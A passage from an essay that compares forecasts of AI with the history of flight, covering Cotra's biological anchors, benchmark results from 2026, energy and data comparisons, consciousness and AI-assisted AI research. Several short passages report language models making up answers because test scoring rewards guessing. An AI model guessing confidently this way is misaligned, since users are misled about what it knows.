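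In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed estimate of this kind. She was forecasting transformative AI, which Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* defines as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future", for instance by automating all the work that speeds up science. Her method had three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.
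2. Estimate how fast better algorithms will reduce that amount.
3. Estimate how fast computing will get cheaper and how much more companies will spend on it, and find the year in which they can afford the training.

The brain enters at the first step. As Ahuja and Schmidt explain in a review of her work, Cotra used six different biological frameworks, or "anchors", and she combined them in a weighted average. The simplest counts what one brain computes while it grows up. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to do what a brain does. Thirty-two years last about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is

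10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

The largest anchor is the computation done by the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary past, about 10⁴¹ operations. Three anchors in between are based on training a network that computes about as much per second as a brain, and they depend on how much experience the network needs before it can tell whether a change has helped. If this takes an hour instead of a second, training takes 3,600 times as much computation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the whole calculation gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

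Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Moravec's method worthless, and sets out his case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through an imaginary conversation with Moravec. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a builder with a given amount of knowledge would need. Moravec could extend a graph of the first, but he knew hardly anything about the other two, and ignorance of either is enough to ruin the forecast.

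The aircraft of 1903 fit this objection well. Langley's had more power than the Wrights' and needed less to stay up, but he still failed because he lacked other knowledge. Yudkowsky was confident that a skilled builder could make a mind with less computation than a brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once, whereas a chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another. Any parallel calculation can also run in sequence, but not every sequential calculation can run in parallel.

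He also pointed out that people had foreseen flying machines without foreseeing that they would arrive in 1903. He thinks forecasters can often predict that an invention will come but almost never when. Cotra's defenders replied that she was estimating the latest plausible date for AI. They argued that if the methods of 2020 would be affordable by the 2050s, better methods could only bring AI sooner. But Cotra gave 2052 as her median, which is different from a latest plausible date.

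### How the forecasts fared

The largest training runs have grown steadily enough to compare with these thresholds. OpenAI's GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ operations in 2020. Google's PaLM, trained on 780 billion pieces of text with 540 billion adjustable connections, passed 10²⁴ in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), citing the research group Epoch AI, says computation has grown 3.6 times a year since 2020, which is a tenfold increase about every 1.8 years. The table's date for 10²⁶ is calculated from this growth rate, not taken from any developer's figures.

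| Operations in training | What the number stands for | When reached | What leading language models could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | A lifetime, on a low estimate of the brain | 2020 | Write fluent paragraphs; add three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time |
| 10²⁴ | A lifetime at 10¹⁵ operations per second | 2022 | Explain jokes; solve 58% of a set of primary-school maths problems |
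| 10²⁶ | A lifetime, at the top of Carlsmith's range | About late 2025 | Complete software tasks that take a skilled person hours |
| 10⁴¹ | All of animal evolution | Not reached | – |

Nothing abrupt happened at 10²⁴. PaLM was the best language model of its day, but it could not have done an office job. By December 2026, four years later, AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also did a growing share of AI research, though people still directed it. Shorty said the details would take "a few years" after the milestone, so he looks much closer to the truth than Longs. But Kokotajlo deliberately left the milestone vague. If it requires as many connections as a brain has, about 10¹⁴, the leading models whose sizes are public acquired these abilities while still well short of it.

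Cotra's forecast came close on spending and the price of computing, but it was much too low on algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, adjusted its result downwards, and estimated that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year. She said she had spent less time on this than on any other part of the forecast. Epoch AI later put the figure at 200 per cent. Because of this error and smaller ones in the same direction, she forecast that effective computation, the amount of computing multiplied by how well people use it, would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

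The difference matters a great deal over a long distance. Astral Codex Ten puts the gap between GPT-3 and Cotra's typical requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². If growth is constant, the time to cross it is

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, these give 2042 and 2032. Cotra's own date was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth to slow. Tom Davidson's revised version of her model gave 2030 when John Crox put in Epoch AI's figures. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

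On the faster figures, effective computation had covered only about half the distance by the end of 2026. Either the second half matters less than Cotra's model implies, since AI can already do so much, or the abilities still missing are the ones that need the most computation. According to the same source, the invention around 2024 of models that reason at length before answering caused a jump in the length of tasks they could complete, and Cotra's model had no term for this.

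Yudkowsky expected AI well before the 2050s and will probably be right, but mostly for a reason he did not emphasise. He thought researchers would find a new way to build minds, making Cotra's calculations irrelevant. As of early 2026, Astral Codex Ten saw no such discovery and held that the existing approach had improved faster than Cotra assumed. It credits Yudkowsky with reasoning that AI would come early either way, because people would look for something else if deep learning proved slow. Moravec, by contrast, correctly explained where the computing power would come from but got the date of AI wrong.

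Kokotajlo was right that a list of the brain's unexplained features is a poor reason to expect a long wait for artificial intelligence. His belief in larger networks and longer training also held up well, but the evidence for it came from neural networks, which had improved with size for years before he wrote. A forecaster could have reached the same view from those results without knowing about the Wright brothers. In 1903, a forecaster who compared only engines would have expected Langley to fly before the Wrights, but his aircraft failed.

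## Where thinking differs from flying

Forecasts based on flight compare computing power to engine power, but thinking also differs from flying in ways that have little to do with power. People disagree about how to measure thinking, it covers far more than one skill, and much of machines' knowledge comes from human writing. By Bartha's test, a difference matters only if it bears on the conclusion. A difference can therefore undermine the claim that machines will surpass people without affecting the claim that they can think by another mechanism.

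### One model, two scores

Everyone who weighs or times the same aeroplane gets the same figure, and the figure means the same thing ten years later, but intelligence has no measure like that. Different measures of flight can still rank flyers differently. A butterfly, for example, travels farther than an airliner per unit of energy.

ARC Prize, a foundation that sets puzzles for AI systems, says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a system has artificial general intelligence if it can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation's third test, ARC-AGI-3, uses simple turn-based games, all of which people can solve. The system isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer what counts as winning and plan its moves.

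In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 or 70.3 per cent, depending on the software that connected it to the games. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the adapted setup, it keeps its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses that reasoning when it grows long. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's other score comes from ARC Prize's results table, which does not name the setup, though it is probably an adapted one.

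| Model | Developer | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | OpenAI | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's model leads on the standard setup and OpenAI's on the adapted one. The setup can also matter more than how much a model reasons. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7 per cent on the adapted setup, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on the adapted setup with the 7.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that Sol had used the standard setup. On the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

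OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had already criticized the standard setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the company argued that a test never measures a model alone, and ARC Prize replied that comparisons are fair only if every model uses the same setup. Both are right, but about different questions. A person playing the games remembers the reason for the last move, so the score with OpenAI's settings is the better guide to what a whole system can do, while the standard score is better for comparing models. Aeronautical engineers also study both the wing and the whole aircraft, but unlike AI researchers, they can calculate how one affects the other.

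An index that combines many tests has a different weakness, which is that a model's score can change when the tests do. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had scored eight times as high as Sol on the standard ARC-AGI-3. By November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra level with a model that scored 57, probably because the firm had changed the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed one set of science questions because the best models had saturated it, meaning they all scored too near the top for the test to distinguish them. ARC Prize is preparing a fourth test for the same reason, whereas aeroplanes can still be weighed in kilograms however heavy they become.

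In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to using mathematics as a test of AI, although it seems a firmer test because a proof is either correct or not. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major outstanding problems in many fields, but describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Until recently, when a famous problem was solved, it was a reliable sign that someone had had new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified them until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists complain that AI solutions often appear in a rush, without a proper account of the methods or of earlier work.

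Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that understanding gives mathematics its value, but notes that people have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, doubts that mathematicians put understanding first, given how poorly they have looked after their students and ideas.

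Neither reply removes the difficulty, which arises because the machine uses a different mechanism. Having crossed a country shows that a person is fit if they walked, but not if they flew. Similarly, solving a problem was good evidence of understanding when only people solved problems, because they could hardly do so without it. A machine that reaches the same result differently may lack that understanding.

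The lack of an agreed measure weakens the claim that machines will surpass people in intelligence as a whole, because nobody can say exactly what that would involve. It weakens claims about particular tasks much less, since whether a machine has proved a theorem does not depend on what else it can do.

### Proofs and guesses

Flying is one capability, but people use the word "intelligence" for many. AI has now shown some of these at a level few people reach. Faisal reports that in 2026 OpenAI produced a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, and that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

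Systems of this kind do worse at some tasks that most people would consider easier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Skill at one kind of puzzle also does not always carry over to another. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on ARC Prize's second test and 2.6 per cent on its third.

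Models also make up answers. In November Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on factual questions, but an accuracy score does not show how often a model makes up an answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. One gives wrong answers to 24 of the other 40 and responds "I don't know" to 16, while the other responds "I don't know" to all 40. Both score 60 per cent, but a user can rely only on the second model's answers.

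Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame much of this guessing on the way developers score tests. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, a guess with a one in ten chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs a point, the same guess is worth

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8

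and the model does better to decline.

A further weakness concerns purpose. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wants. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told The Washington Post (2026) that he tries to solve a problem as part of a broader programme, whereas the models "don’t have broader agendas". However, Mowshowitz also quotes a test in which Astra scored four times as high as the previous best model on alignment, partly because it asked permission before acting.

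Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, expected something like this pattern. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model's ARC-AGI-3 result impressive but no proof of general intelligence, and suspected that the model would do best where someone can verify the answer. The proofs fit his expectation, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, while only the user can judge whether a model has understood a vague request.

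This unevenness makes AI more like an aeroplane. A 747 flies faster than any bird but cannot land on a branch, and a machine that works by a different mechanism from an animal's is likely to have different strengths. But engineers could have predicted from the shape of the wing that a 747 would be unable to perch, whereas nobody could have predicted from the design of a language model that it would prove the Riemann hypothesis and misread a simple instruction. AI's generality therefore supports the analogy as a description of how machines differ from animals, but it makes a few spectacular successes weaker evidence that AI can do everything else people can.

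### Watts and words

The brain's 20 watts make a striking contrast with a data centre, but a data centre serves a great many people at once. A fairer comparison counts the energy for one task. Google's engineers measured the energy behind the median text prompt to the company's Gemini apps in May 2025. They got 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and machines that stood idle in reserve. A brain uses that much in

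0.24 × 3,600 ÷ 20 ≈ 43 seconds

If a person would need ten minutes to write the same answer, the model used about a fourteenth of the energy that the person's brain would use in that time.

Longer tasks can use more energy than a short prompt. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task. If each task had a 10-kilowatt server to itself, it would use 6.7 kilowatt-hours, as much as a brain uses in two weeks. If 50 tasks shared the server, each would use 0.13 kilowatt-hours, which a brain uses in less than seven hours. Both scenarios are assumptions, and the comparison depends almost entirely on which is closer to the truth.

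More reasoning does not always cost more. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 per cent at medium effort, and the run cost $48,090. At maximum effort it scored 62.7 per cent, and the run cost less, $26,098, because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

These figures leave out training. Meta reported that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in 2024, for 30.84 million chip-hours on chips that draw up to 700 watts. At full power, that comes to about 21,600 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years, so the training took as much energy as about 6,200 brains use in that time. But Meta had to train the model only once, and it can be copied any number of times, while every child has to learn from scratch.

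The same model allows a comparison of words. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token of English averages about three-quarters of a word. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on as little text as a child hears, estimate that children meet fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The ratio is at least

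15 × 10¹² × 0.75 ÷ 10⁸ ≈ 110,000

Children also see, hear and touch things. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argues that the eyes alone supply more data than any library. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

which is about twice as much as the text of those 15 trillion tokens. Yet most of what a child sees in one second is almost the same as in the second before, and blind children learn to talk about as well as other children. Sight is therefore unlikely to make up for most of the missing words. The comparison also leaves out whatever structure the genome gives a child's brain before the first word.

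Llama learned far more than any child does, including several languages, programming and a good deal of law and medicine. In the first BabyLM Challenge, with results published in 2023, the best networks trained on 100 million words outscored some models trained on trillions. The tests mostly covered grammar and simple understanding. Much of the extra text apparently goes toward knowledge of the world, which would also take a child a very long time to acquire.

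Kokotajlo's example of a good argument for a long wait was that people learn from far fewer examples than machines do. That is still true of training, but results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it is no longer true of every new task. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels, although the games were new to it. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand.

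The question becomes how much machine thinking costs and who will pay for it, as it was for the mine owners who bought Newcomen's engine. None of this affects whether a machine can think by another mechanism.

### Learning from what people wrote

The Wrights copied a principle from birds, and Ader copied a bat's anatomy. Language models are trained to imitate a written record of human thinking, and birds leave no such record of flight. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known account of this difference in his October 2025 essay *Animals vs Ghosts*.

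Karpathy was responding to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and reward. Sutton had criticised language models for imitating people instead of learning from experience as animals do. Karpathy answered, much as Zador had argued, that animals do not start from nothing, because evolution gives them some abilities at birth. A newborn zebra, for example, can run. Researchers cannot rerun evolution, so they give a network its starting structure by training it to predict text from the internet.

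Karpathy thinks this produces a different kind of intelligence. He calls language models "ghosts" because they are imperfect replicas of the people whose documents they learned from. Animals evolved under pressure to survive, whereas ghosts were shaped by pressure to predict text, then to solve problems that a program can mark and to please the people who rate their answers. He thinks developers may gradually make ghosts more like animals, or the two may stay different permanently. He suggests that ghosts may be to animals what aeroplanes are to birds.

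Karpathy's comparison fits the finished machines better than it fits how they were made. An aeroplane would fly just as well if birds had never existed, but nobody could train a language model if people had never written anything. The aeroplane is therefore independent evidence that flight does not need a bird's mechanism. A language model is weaker evidence that thinking does not need a brain's mechanism, because it shows what a machine can do after human brains have done much of the thinking and written it down.

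The medallists' declaration makes a related complaint, that AI systems produce results by building on a vast amount of earlier human work. The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* describes the Leiden Declaration, which objects to AI companies using published research without consent. Mathematicians also build on earlier work, but they are expected to cite it.

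The history of the board game Go suggests that machines can do more than recombine what people have written, so this dependence need not limit what they can achieve. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from the rules and from playing against itself, and in 2017 it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It could learn this way because the rules determine who has won. Formal mathematics offers a similar signal, since software can check new proofs, and the proofs of 2026 go beyond anything in the training text. It is less clear whether machines can invent ideas and not just apply them, which ARC Prize intends its fourth test to measure.

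Because AI systems learn from people, the flight analogy is weaker evidence that machines can reach human abilities by a wholly separate route. But learning from people is also a reason to expect machines to reach those abilities sooner. Early aircraft builders had to discover almost everything for themselves, and they would have progressed much faster with a million detailed records of how to fly.

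### Experience

Anyone can see whether a machine is flying, but consciousness, in the sense of having experiences, may not consist of anything a machine can be seen to do. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that even a complete account of what a brain does would leave open why any of it feels like something. If he is right, no proof or test score can settle whether a machine is conscious.

Chalmers thinks a machine could be conscious. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, so that the person's behaviour never changes. He finds it hard to believe that the person's experiences would fade while they went on sincerely describing them, and concludes that consciousness depends on how a system is organised rather than what it is made of. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts this. He argues that consciousness probably depends on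 being a living body that has to keep itself alive, and that a chip could not do everything a neuron does. His view resembles Searle's, that simulating a process is different from reproducing it.

Experiments have not settled the question. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a study of 256 people that tested two leading theories of consciousness against each other. Global workspace theory ties consciousness to information that the brain broadcasts widely. Integrated information theory ties it to a system's physical structure of cause and effect, and implies that an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a brain perfectly. The recordings contradicted important predictions of both theories. Asking a machine whether it is conscious does not help much either, because a language model is trained on many human descriptions of experience and can produce similar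 ones whether or not it experiences anything.

Consciousness matters a great deal to how people ought to treat a machine, but a machine that proves theorems or runs a company does so whether or not it feels anything.

### Machines that help to build machines

An aeroplane contributes nothing to the design of the next one. Steam engines came a little closer, because they helped to make the iron for more engines, but people still did all the designing. In 1775 the ironmaster John Wilkinson used his new boring machine to make a cylinder accurate enough for Watt's engine, and by the next year one of Watt's engines was blowing air into Wilkinson's furnace.

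AI has begun to do some of the work of designing AI. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a computer program and an automatic test selects the best ones. It made one calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which shortened the training as a whole by 1 per cent. Speeding up a single step usually saves much less time overall, because the step is only a small part of the whole.

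Some contributions look smaller once someone checks them. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) examines an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited another model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra changed roughly 130,000 of the model's about 800 million weights (0.016 per cent), and Qwen's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. But the unedited model had scored so badly because, on 93 per cent of the problems, it repeated itself until it ran out of room. With its long reasoning mode off, which is the default, it scored 44 to 52 per cent without any editing. Astra's edits to a Google model that rarely gets stuck in this way raised that model's score from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent.

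Choosing what to study may be harder to automate than writing code, but Mowshowitz doubts that a lack of such judgement will hold AI back for long. He reports that GPT-6.2 Astra set a record on TasteVal, a test of judgement about experiments. He cautions that the test may measure skill in designing experiments more than taste in choosing them, and that some of the answers may have leaked to the model.

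The parts that stay slow limit the overall gain. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of the work of research ten times as fast, while people do the rest at their old pace. The total time falls to

0.8 ÷ 10 + 0.2 = 0.28

of what it was, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could not raise that above 5 until it took over some of the remaining fifth.

Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the problems get harder. If each generation of AI cut the time needed to build the next by 20 per cent, and the first took 12 months, the second would take 9.6 and the third 7.7. If this pattern continued indefinitely, all the generations would fit within five years, but a shortage of chips or the length of experiments would eventually break it. If each generation were also 25 per cent harder to build than the last, the two effects would cancel, since 0.8 ×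 1.25 = 1, and every generation would take 12 months.

This difference weakens forecasts more than it weakens any other claim based on flight. Human designers set the pace at which aircraft improved, and a better aeroplane did not make them work any faster. Anyone who expects AI to follow a similar curve has to assume that its growing share of AI research will do little to speed up that research, or that harder problems will cancel out the gain.
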